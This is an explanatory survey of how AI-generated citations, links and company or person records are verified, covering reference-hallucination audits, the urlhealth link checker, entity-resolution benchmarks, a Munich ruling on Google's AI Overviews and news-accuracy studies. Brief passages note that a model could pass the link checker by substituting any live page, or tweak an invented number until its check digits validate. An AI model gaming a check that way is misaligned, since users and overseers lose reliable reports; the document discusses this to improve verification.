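Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to separate stale web addresses from hallucinated (fabricated) ones. Their program requested each cited address and, if the request failed, searched the archive for a copy from any date. It counted the failed address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

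They applied this to the answers that ten models and research agents gave to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed, and between 3% and 13% counted as fabricated. The fabrication rate was 10.7% for the agents as a group, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. The two agents tested differed widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had a rate of 13.3%, the highest of all ten systems, while OpenAI's agent had 3.5%. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

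About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, which is consistent with the agent taking addresses from a search index that included some dead pages. None of the failed links from four other OpenAI models had archived copies. Those models were probably writing some addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results, though the finding rests on only about 110 failed links.

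The archive has no copy of many real pages, and if one of those pages disappears, the method counts its address as fabricated. An invented address can also match an archived one and count as stale. Some websites return an ordinary page for any address, and the archive may hold copies of such pages. Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, but they acknowledge that gaps in the archive inflate the count. The 3–13% range is better read as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

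They also collected 168,021 addresses from three newer models answering questions in 32 fields, and 8.2% failed. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The program took these addresses from the search results that each provider's interface returned, so the failures probably come more from dead pages in search indexes than from the models inventing addresses.

### Letting a model check its own links

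Rao and colleagues turned their method into urlhealth, a tool of 83 lines of Python that a model can call while it writes. The tool returns one of four labels:

- LIVE, if the page loads normally.
- DEAD, if the server reports that the page does not exist (the familiar 404 error) but the archive has a copy.
- LIKELY_HALLUCINATED, if the server reports a 404 and the archive has no copy.
- UNKNOWN, for every other error, including blocked requests and failed connections.

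Three models answered 435 questions with access to the tool and could replace bad links over several rounds. The share of links that were dead or fabricated fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures exclude links the tool labelled UNKNOWN, which made up 10% to 20% of the total.

The experiment used the same tool to correct the links and to score them, so a model could succeed by replacing a fabricated address with any page that loads. The study did not measure whether the new page was a suitable source. Check digits carry a similar risk, because an assistant can adjust a made-up number until it passes. The risk would be worse for company numbers, because so much of the range is assigned that a few guesses might find one that exists.

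A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. Forty-eight fabricated links remained, some after as many as 14 rounds of correction. In the model's final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live. Ordinary software could have prevented this by deleting every flagged link before the answer reached the user.

### Invented references in published papers

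Authors who use AI assistants sometimes publish references that the assistants invented, and several teams searched for such references in 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe an audit in *The Lancet* that covered only PubMed Central. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked papers from leading conferences on machine learning and computer security, and *GhostCite* covered similar papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education, and İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined 50 surveys of research on language models.

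| Audit | What counts as invented or suspect | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | The DOI or PubMed number belongs to a different work, and the title is in no major database | 1 in 458 papers in 2025, 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The rise in unmatched titles since language models came into wide use | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025, depending on the archive |
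| Russinovich and colleagues | No such work exists, or the authors are substantially different | About 1 in 20 papers at two 2025 conferences had two or more |
| *GhostCite* | The closest title found is less than 90% similar | 2,530 of 2.2 million references flagged, or 0.12% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | The reference contains fabricated information, confirmed by hand | 2.3% of papers at one 2026 conference |
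| İlter | No publication matches the title and authors, after a search and review by hand | 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14% |

The findings look contradictory partly because some studies count invented references and others count the papers that contain them. A paper with 50 references has 50 chances to include one, so even a small rate per reference can affect many papers.

Estimates depend even more on which references count as fabricated. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central, or about 0.004%, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same archive. The *Lancet* figure includes earlier years, when the problem was rarer, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The *Lancet* audit considered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it excluded invented references without one, and it flagged a reference only if both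 its identifier and its title failed verification.

Zhao and colleagues instead counted all titles they could not find and subtracted the rate of such titles before language models came into wide use, assuming that ordinary errors and gaps in the databases had stayed constant. They estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives in 2025, extrapolating from data up to August. The method can't identify which references are invented, and it would wrongly include titles that went unmatched for any other new reason.

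*HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, or about 1 in 90. Russinovich and colleagues report a much higher rate for the same conference, 1 in 20, even though they counted only papers with at least two suspect citations. They checked references automatically, for about four cents per paper in one scan, and describe the results as "likely" hallucinations.

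The audits are more consistent on the trend. The share of papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to Rao and colleagues' summary of *HalluCitation Matters* (2026). The *Lancet* audit found invented references in only 1 in 2,828 papers for 2023. Review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85% of the invented ones remained.

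### When a real record fails the test

In the first version of the study, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references were "phantoms", meaning they led to nothing. A reader's question prompted İlter to recheck the data, withdraw that figure and replace it with 0.14% in the corrected version.

The original program extracted references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear, so it read a valid DOI and the text after it as one long identifier, which did not resolve. It also treated fragments of tables as references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 supposed phantoms was fabricated, and the new audit automatically confirmed that 652 of them were real works. Nine of the 13 references that İlter now considers fabricated were in papers that the first program had failed to read.

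Even with clean data, an identifier can fail for reasons unrelated to fabrication. Many websites block automated requests. In Rao and colleagues' larger dataset, 7% to 17% of addresses returned a "forbidden" error, depending on the model, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. The researchers opened a sample of 383 in a real browser, and all but 0.3% belonged to working sites. Reddit limits how many requests a program can make, and GPT-5.1's results contained 15,273 Reddit addresses. Counting them as dead would have raised the model's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

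Indexes are also incomplete. İlter found 19 real works that were missing from the databases the program searched. These databases often omit theses, technical reports and workshop papers, many of which have no DOI. The digital library of the computing society ACM also displays identifiers beginning 10.5555 that look like DOIs but never resolve, because nobody has registered them.

Off-the-shelf checkers get many of these cases wrong. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references, 71 confirmed as sound and 33 as problematic. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their audit, missed only one problematic reference but flagged 36 sound ones. The audit used a narrower definition than the tool's general warnings, so its error rate may be lower. The conference ICLR also used an automated checker on its 2026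 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms, according to *HALLMARK*.

False alarms do the most harm when fabrication is rare. Suppose that 14 in 10,000 references are invented, as in İlter's sample, and that a checker performs as RefChecker did in Badalova and Mayr's test. For every 10,000 references, it would flag about 14 invented ones and more than 5,000 real ones, so an editor who rejected papers because of these flags would almost always be wrong.

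A better checker looks for the real work that a reference resembles and compares the two. Khajavi and colleagues' system, CITECHECK, searches several scholarly databases by title, then searches the web if they find nothing. A language model then scores how well the reference matches the closest record, from 0 to 10. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a clearly different title, a second model call reviews the case.

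CITECHECK correctly classified 89% of 792 test references as accurate, slightly wrong or invented, compared with 83% for the best model with web search and worked examples. It did best on wholly invented references. Small errors in references to real works were harder to distinguish from acceptable formatting differences.

The test may have been too easy, since GPT-4o-mini wrote all the false references and every one concerned physics. Rao and colleagues note that another checker, CiteAudit, reached 97% accuracy on generated examples but 90% on real ones. Two references in İlter's sample would pass a simple existence test, because each gives a real paper's correct preprint number but a false list of authors. Comparing authors automatically flagged only two of the nine references that mixed details from real works, partly because some titles were so altered that the search never found the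 originals.

A checker also needs a way to report that a result is uncertain. İlter's corrected program reports "not found" when every lookup finished and nothing matched, and "not checked" when a lookup failed. Even a completed search can be inconclusive. Zhao, Tang and Qian put weak matches in a middle category. They examined 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, while 15 remained uncertain.

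A failed lookup is stronger evidence that a record doesn't exist in an official register than in a scholarly database, because a British company doesn't exist until it is registered, whereas a database may simply have missed a paper. A real company's number can still return nothing if it lacks a leading zero or prefix, or if the copy of the register predates the company, so the checker has to rule out both before rejecting the number. A successful lookup can also mislead, because someone can register a name after models have repeatedly invented it.

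## Whether the record is about the right company or person

A real company number may lead to the record of a different company. *Entity resolution* means deciding whether two names or records refer to the same company or person. A checker can miss a match, for instance because a company has changed its name. A checker can also match two different entities, usually because their names are alike, and attach facts about one to the other. This is called *conflation*, and it is hard to notice because each fact in the answer may be true of one of them.

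Two records that look related may stand in any of these relations:

- They describe the same entity. A company that changes its name is still the same company.
- They describe separate companies in one corporate family, such as a parent and its subsidiary. Each has its own number, directors and debts.
- They share a name and nothing else.

Suppose a register lists Maria Keller as a director of Alder Bridge Holdings Ltd, the parent of Alder Bridge Ltd (both companies are invented). That entry doesn't make Keller a director of Alder Bridge Ltd, because a parent and its subsidiary have separate boards.

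### Matching records by name

Suppose a newspaper reports that someone is suing "Maria Keller of Alder Bridge", and an assistant finds two companies called Alder Bridge. Everything in this table is invented.

| | British register | Irish register |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Alder Bridge Ltd | ALDER BRIDGE LIMITED |
| Business | Civil engineering | Property letting |
| Director | Maria Keller | KELLER, MARIA |
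| Born | June 1979 | October 1988 |
| Appointed | March 2024 | May 2019 |

Matching software usually works in three steps:

1. It normalises the names, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. It converts everything to lower case, removes punctuation, puts first names before surnames and treats "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word. Both companies become "alder bridge ltd" and both directors become "maria keller".
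2. It selects the pairs of records that are worth comparing, a step called *blocking*. Comparing each of $n$ records with every other takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or about 12.5 trillion for a register of five million companies. The software therefore compares only records that share a key, such as an uncommon word in the name. The word "alder" brings these two companies together.
3. It compares each selected pair field by field, computes a score, and accepts the pair if the score is high enough.

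The names in the two register entries now match, but the countries and dates of birth conflict, so a program that compares those details keeps the entries apart. It still can't determine which Maria Keller the newspaper report is about, because the report gives no country or date of birth. An assistant that takes the first search result may attach the lawsuit to the wrong person.

### Companies in the same family

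Companies with dissimilar names can also be related. HEICO Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC, but nobody could learn that by comparing the two names. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) measures how well software finds such links, using the public benchmark CORPFAM.

The data come from American government contracts. Each award record identifies the supplier and the ultimate parent that the supplier reported when it registered. The 6.6 million records for the 2025 fiscal year covered 104,459 entities. Most entities that reported a parent named themselves, which was correct because they had no corporate owner. Gupta removed these and some other entries that did not describe real families, which left 13,716 links between a company and its parent. For each link, the benchmark adds three false ones that pair a company with the parent of a different family.

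In 55% of the true links, the two names were identical after normalisation. In another 21.5%, they shared at least one distinctive word, not counting common ones such as "Holdings" and "International". In the other 23.5%, they shared none. The table gives each method's *recall*, the percentage of true links it found.

| Method | Identical names | Shared word | No shared word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
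| Overlap of distinctive words | 99.2 | 43.5 | 0.0 |
| Similarity of the character sequence | 100.0 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Three-character fragments, rare ones weighted more | 100.0 | 49.9 | 4.2 |
| Sentence embeddings | 100.0 | 64.3 | 4.7 |

Gupta's headline figures of 100.0%, 49.9% and 4.2% are for three-character fragments. The last method uses a small neural network to turn each name into a list of 384 numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. It found more of the links between names that share a word, but hardly any more of the links between names that don't.

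Most of the hardest links, those without a shared word, would never reach the comparison step. The full list of 114,230 entities gives 6.5 billion possible pairs, so Gupta tried seven ways of selecting which pairs to compare, including similar spelling, similar sound, a shared postcode or city, and similar embeddings. No single method selected even 3% of these links. Together, the seven methods proposed 13 million pairs but missed 93.2% of these links, and a better method of comparison could not have found the ones they missed.

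Addresses help little, because a holding company often does no business of its own. Only 5.9% of the parents had received an award themselves, and the data contain no address for the rest. Even when both companies had an address, the addresses agreed in at most 10% of true links.

The links are much easier to find in a document that states who owns whom. Listed American companies attach a schedule of subsidiaries, known as Exhibit 21, to the annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An assistant with a search tool could look there, but Gupta did not test this, or whether language models had already learned such facts in training. The low recall figures therefore apply to name-matching software, not to current assistants.

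False matches are also a problem at this scale. The fragment method wrongly accepted 3.2% of the false links that shared a blocking key. Ordinary word-based blocking proposed 1.5 million pairs. At the same error rate, the method would accept nearly 50,000 false links, more than three times the number of true links in the benchmark. A single false link between companies in two different families can merge both families, because software that groups companies into families follows links in chains.

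### Checking the links against SEC filings

Links between companies whose names share no words might be errors in the contract data. To test this, Gupta compared 1,575 links with the subsidiary schedules in 160 SEC filings. The schedules confirmed 64.2% of the links between companies with no shared word in their names. A link's absence from the schedule is weak evidence against it, because companies may leave out minor subsidiaries.

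Long lists of company names can produce matches by chance, so Gupta ran the same comparison with the wrong documents. Schedules from randomly chosen other companies confirmed 0.16% of the links, and other documents from the right company confirmed 0.41%. A harder control, which used the wrong company's schedule closest in length to the right one, confirmed 5.8%. This last figure, which the paper's summary omits, is still far below 64.2%. Most of the hard links in the sample therefore appear to be real.

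The government's bulk download and its lookup service for single companies do not always list the same parent for a company. Both sources named a separate parent for 248 companies. The parent's identifier was the same in 64.9% of these cases, and the parent was substantially different in 18.5%. Gupta found three causes: the owner had changed between the two snapshots, the registration had not been updated after a takeover, or the entry was wrong. The 18.5% is a rough figure because a download stopped early, so most identifiers in the lookup sample start with the same letter.

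Some entries were obviously wrong. The data named an Australian subsidiary as the ultimate parent of Raytheon, the American defence company, and a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management entities. Gupta tried to remove such errors with a rule that flagged corporate families if their companies' names had nothing in common, but it also flagged Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, whose subsidiaries are genuine. Gupta then reviewed 28 large families by hand and excluded eight. Comparing names would also not expose deliberately false filings.

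### How a high score can hide false matches

Researchers often summarise a matcher's performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of accepted pairs that are correct. If $TP$ is the number of matches accepted, $FP$ the number of non-matches accepted and $FN$ the number of matches rejected, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The formula leaves out non-matches that a program correctly rejects. If nearly all the pairs in a test are matches, the program can accept almost every wrong pair and still score well.

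Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Algorithms*, report results of exactly this kind. They work at Spain's central bank, which has to identify the foreign companies that Spanish lenders report to it. They took 65 Portuguese cases from a single day and tested nine methods of comparing the reported name with the official one. The published percentages fit a test with 58 matches and 5 non-matches, which gives these counts for three of the methods:

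| Method | Matches accepted | Matches rejected | Non-matches accepted | Non-matches rejected | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 55 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 96.5% | 20% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 58 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 96.7% | 80% |
| DeBERTa | 58 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95.9% | 100% |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-matches that a method accepts. Cosine similarity, a standard formula for comparing texts, had the same accuracy as Copilot and almost the same F1, but Copilot accepted four of the five wrong names and cosine similarity accepted only one. DeBERTa, a small language model, accepted every pair and still had an F1 of nearly 96%. The paper's summary wrongly describes the chatbots' false-positive rates of 40–80% as "lower" than the 20–40% of traditional methods.

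The study has only five non-matches, so each mistake changes the rate by 20 percentage points, and the results can't show which method is safer. Its labels also test whether a name is correct, which is slightly different from whether it refers to the right company. The workflow finds the official name by looking up the company's identifier, and the "rejected" label covers misspelt and outdated names, so a model that accepted an old name may have recognised the right company. For a central bank that wants correct names in its files, accepting the old name is still an error.

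CORPFAM also shows how a single score can mislead. The fragment method had an overall F1 of 76.8% but found only 4.2% of the hardest links. In an early version of the benchmark, a trained model reached an F1 of 88% on those links. Parents usually lack an address, and the false links in that version contained no parents, so the model had learned to treat a missing address as a sign of a true link.

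### Sanctions lists and namesakes

Banks have to check their customers against sanctions lists, which makes false matches a daily problem. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians. The records came from OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines such sources into one database. Its analysts judged whether the records matched in about two-thirds of the pairs. The rest are all matches that followed automatically from an analyst's decision, such as two records of the same person holding the same office.

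The error shares that Smith and colleagues report imply the last two columns of this table:

| Method | F1 | Non-matches accepted | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "same" every time | 87.0% | 100% | 0% |
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 62% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 6% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 3% | 8% |

The rule-based matcher had an F1 of 91.3% but accepted about three in five non-matches. OpenSanctions deliberately sets its threshold low because its analysts review the results and a missed match could let a sanctioned person through. The same setting would be dangerous in an assistant that answers without review.

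The language models did much better, even though blocking had already removed the easy non-matches. Many of their errors involved names in different alphabets or small discrepancies, such as a date off by one day. Most of the sources are public, so the models may have seen some of the records in training.

These results may not carry over to an assistant searching a register. In the test, 77% of the pairs were matches, whereas a search for a common name returns mostly wrong records. Suppose a search returns 50 candidates, one of them right. If GPT-4o judged each separately and accepted 4% of the wrong ones, it would accept about two wrong records along with the right one. Comparing all the candidates side by side might avoid these errors, but Smith and colleagues tested only pairs.

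Their standard prompt also told the models to answer "same" unless they found a conflict, and not to count missing information as a difference. That makes sense when most pairs are matches. But the newspaper's "Maria Keller of Alder Bridge" conflicts with neither of the two invented register entries, so this rule would match the report to both.

Smith and colleagues also describe a real pair of namesakes, two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The rule-based matcher gave the pair a similarity score of 0.98, close to the maximum, even though the men have different national identity numbers, different fathers and addresses in different places. The identity numbers distinguish the two entries, but they can't be used to tell which man a news report is about if the report gives only his name.

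### The Munich ruling against Google

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued a preliminary injunction against Google in case 26 O 869/26, which concerned who is responsible when an AI system mixes up companies. The court ordered Google to stop spreading a list of claims about a Munich publisher and its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

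The claims appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results. In January, the publisher searched for its own name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The resulting summaries began with "Yes" and included claims that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, charged for business listings after phone calls that never took place, and changed its name to avoid identification.

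Google's AI Overviews had in effect invented a corporate relationship between a publisher and other companies. One of their sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), sworn statements confirmed that there was no connection.

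Google pointed out that customers had in fact criticized the publisher on review sites for unfriendly service and for subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The court still prohibited nearly all of the contested claims.

The publisher's lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google said it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they submitted the complaint through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. Later versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which suggests that Google's system could distinguish the two.

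### Who has to check

At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the summary by following its links, and that they knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that Google was still liable. It compared the summary to a magazine cover. German courts can hold a publisher liable for a headline that readers understand on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The summary likewise gave a complete answer, with no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

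In this case, the links would also have been a poor way to check. The false connection wasn't on any of the linked pages, but a user would have had to read all of them to find that out. Links often seem not to support the answers they accompany. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that AI Overviews based on Gemini 3 were right 91% of the time, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers.

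The court thought Google was better placed to check, since it controls the system and can compare a summary with the pages behind it. Germany's highest civil court had earlier limited the liability of ordinary search engines, because they can't review every page they list and the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges did not extend that limit to AI Overviews, because people can use the internet without the summaries and the statements in them were Google's own. If they had, the publisher would have had little legal protection, since it could not sue the owners of the linked pages over a claim they had never made.

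The judges also considered a milder rule that would require Google to review a summary only after a complaint. Google would have broken that rule too, because the publisher had complained and Google had not compared the summary with its sources.

Such a comparison would catch a connection that appears in no source, but not a summary that accurately repeats a page about the wrong company or a page whose author confused two companies. To catch those errors, Google would also have to determine which company each page describes, and a web page may give only a name.

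Google did not accept the court's reasoning. It told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of its summaries were accurate and repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify". *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case on 15 June as still on appeal.

On 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, Regional Court Berlin II reached a different result in a trademark case about AI Overviews that recommended cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. According to *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. It saw the summaries as a way of presenting search results, partly because every statement had a link to a matching result. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just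 a new search format* presents this as the opposite of Munich's conclusion. SKW Schwarz doesn't think the two rulings necessarily conflict, and the facts support that view, since the Berlin summaries largely stayed within their sources while the Munich summaries added a connection that no source contained. The legal questions were different too, because a company can make a defamatory statement without using anyone's trademark.

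PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes another German case, in which a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons in September 2025 because Google's summary, read in full, was not false. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. By late October 2026, Forrester had counted two German courts that treated AI answers as the platform's own speech (*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, 2026).

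Lawmakers and courts in North America have dealt with related defences. A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though DLA Piper notes that they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In an earlier dispute, Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised because the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) cites that case and argues that companies should be liable so that they care about accuracy.

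According to PPC Land, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over false AI-generated statements that an attorney general had sued the company. If the statements had included a case number, anyone could have used it to check the parties in the court's records.

### What an identifier settles

A registry's name and a company number together distinguish the British Alder Bridge from the Irish one. Two different numbers show that the companies are separate legal entities, but a checker needs an ownership record, such as a list of subsidiaries, to tell whether they are related.

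The number doesn't help if the assistant picked the wrong Alder Bridge. Including the registered name, country and address in the answer gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

The company's number also makes it easier to check a director. A small company has only a few directors, so a name such as Maria Keller is usually enough to identify one of them. It is harder to tell whether a bankruptcy, a court judgment or a second directorship belongs to the same Maria Keller. The British register does not publish the personal codes it gives directors, and a court judgment would not normally contain one anyway.

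A month and year of birth helps with rare names but not with common ones. As a rough illustration, suppose that people with the same name have birthdays spread evenly over 50 years, or 600 months. If 49 other people share a director's name, the chance that at least one of them was also born in the same month and year is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{599}{600}\right)^{49} \approx 8\%.$$

With 999 namesakes, the chance that at least one shares the person's month of birth is about 81%. A match on name and month of birth could then easily be a coincidence, so the checker would need something else, such as an address or a full date of birth.

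If the available records contain nothing more, the checker should leave the question open. The Spanish central bank's proposed workflow labels such cases "doubtful" and sends them to a specialist. An assistant can similarly report that Alder Bridge Ltd has a director called Maria Keller, but that it could not establish whether she is the Maria Keller in the lawsuit.

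## Whether the record was in force at the time

A checker who has found the right company and the right Maria Keller still has to find out when Keller was a director. Directors join and leave, and some return years later. The British register can be out of date because companies have 14 days to report these changes and may report them late.

A company can have several directors at once, so a new director's appointment doesn't show whether Keller has left, whereas a record of a new German chancellor does show that the old one has left office. The checker needs Keller's own end date, or a recent record that lists Keller without an end date.

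### Valid time and recording time

*Valid time* is when a fact held in the world, and *recording time* is when the registry entered it. The following dates, all invented, show how the two can differ:

- 4 March 2024: Keller becomes a director of Alder Bridge Ltd. The registrar enters the appointment a week later.
- 1 June 2026: Keller resigns.
- 5 June: The assistant's operator downloads a copy of the register.
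- 10 June: The registrar enters the resignation.
- 12 June: A user asks the assistant whether Keller is a director.

The register has now had two versions of Keller's entry.

| Version | Director from ($a$) | Director until ($b$) | Entered ($c$) | Replaced ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 March 2024 | no end date | 11 March 2024 | 10 June 2026 |
| Updated | 4 March 2024 | 1 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | not replaced |

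To find out whether Keller was a director on day $t$, according to the register as it stood on day $s$, software looks for a version that satisfies

$$a \le t < b \quad \text{and} \quad c \le s < d,$$

where a missing date in the $b$ or $d$ column counts as later than any other.

The user is asking about 12 June, so $t$ is 12 June. The assistant's copy fixes $s$ at 5 June. The original version satisfies both conditions, so the assistant would answer yes. In the live register, $s$ is 12 June and only the updated version is current. Its end date has passed, so the answer is no. The claim that Keller has been a director "since March 2024" is stricter, because the condition on $t$ must hold for every day from the appointment until now.

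Small changes in wording decide whether the assistant's answer on 12 June is true.

| Answer on 12 June | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria Keller is a director." | No | Keller resigned on 1 June. |
| "The register lists Maria Keller as a current director." | No | The registrar entered the resignation on 10 June. |
| "Maria Keller was a director on 5 June." | No | Keller had already resigned. |
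| "The register listed Maria Keller as a director on 5 June." | Yes | The assistant's copy shows this. |
| "According to the register on 12 June, Maria Keller resigned on 1 June." | Yes | The assistant can know this only from a new lookup. |

The copy doesn't establish that Keller was a director on 5 June, even though it bears that date. It shows only what the registrar had entered by then, and Keller's resignation was still missing. A live lookup that day would have returned the same outdated entry. The company had not broken the rules, since it had until 15 June to report the change.

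Even if every company reported on time and the registrar entered each report at once, a copy from 5 June would reliably include only resignations up to about 22 May. An assistant can't remove this delay by checking more often.

Which $s$ to use depends on the question. Someone asking whether Keller was a director on 5 June should use the latest version of the register, because it includes changes the company reported late. Someone asking whether a supplier had reason to believe on 5 June that Keller could sign a contract needs the version the supplier could have seen that day. This second question can't be answered from a registry that overwrites old entries without keeping the recording dates.

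### Outdated office-holders in the EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked 30 core questions in late May and early June 2025, and some broadcasters added questions of local interest, for a total of 3,113. Each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

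Journalists rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated opinion from fact and avoided adding their own slant. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 rated answers to core questions. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

Outdated information was among the most common factual errors, though the report doesn't count it separately. When asked "Who is the Pope?" in the last days of May, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had already succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

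ChatGPT told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz was chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg was NATO's secretary general. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, Friedrich Merz had become chancellor a month earlier, and Mark Rutte had already taken over at NATO. When asked who had won Portugal's elections, Copilot described the 2024 elections and missed the ones held in May 2025.

Some of these errors came from old sources. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Other answers were out of date even though their sources were current. Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information. A better search could have prevented the vaccine error, but Gemini already had the right page.

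The 45% figure includes answers with correct facts but a bad citation, so it is not the share of false answers. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Telling an assistant to prefer one broadcaster's sources may have steered it away from better ones. These limitations don't cast doubt on the errors about the Pope and the chancellor, which anyone can verify.

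The assistants' answers to the BBC's own questions were already improving. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the new round, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%.

### Tests from 2026

The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study. Its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), mentioned plans to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

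The closest newer test is an audit by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, which they describe in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, and Grok 4 scored 95.0%. Accuracy was 16–17% lower when the chatbots had to write their own answers. The underlying paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), calls the BBC a best case for retrieval because search engines index it well.

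Most of the 1,497 wrong answers came from poor retrieval. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it answered from a source on the same topic that gave different facts. Chatbots that found a correct source almost always took the right answer from it.

This is encouraging, but the test avoids much of the difficulty with office-holders. A model's training data contains nothing about an event that happened today, but it may include thousands of pages naming the previous chancellor.

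A user may also have outdated information and ask, for example, what "Chancellor Scholz" did this week. Suzgun and Zou tested a related problem by adding one false detail to each question in a set of American and Canadian questions. Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70%, and GPT-5's fell to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the correct final answer only 55% of the time.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including "timeliness". Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

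### Memory against a newer record

A model given the current record may not use it. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) uses the term "prior dominance" for a model's tendency to favor its parametric memory over the text it is given.

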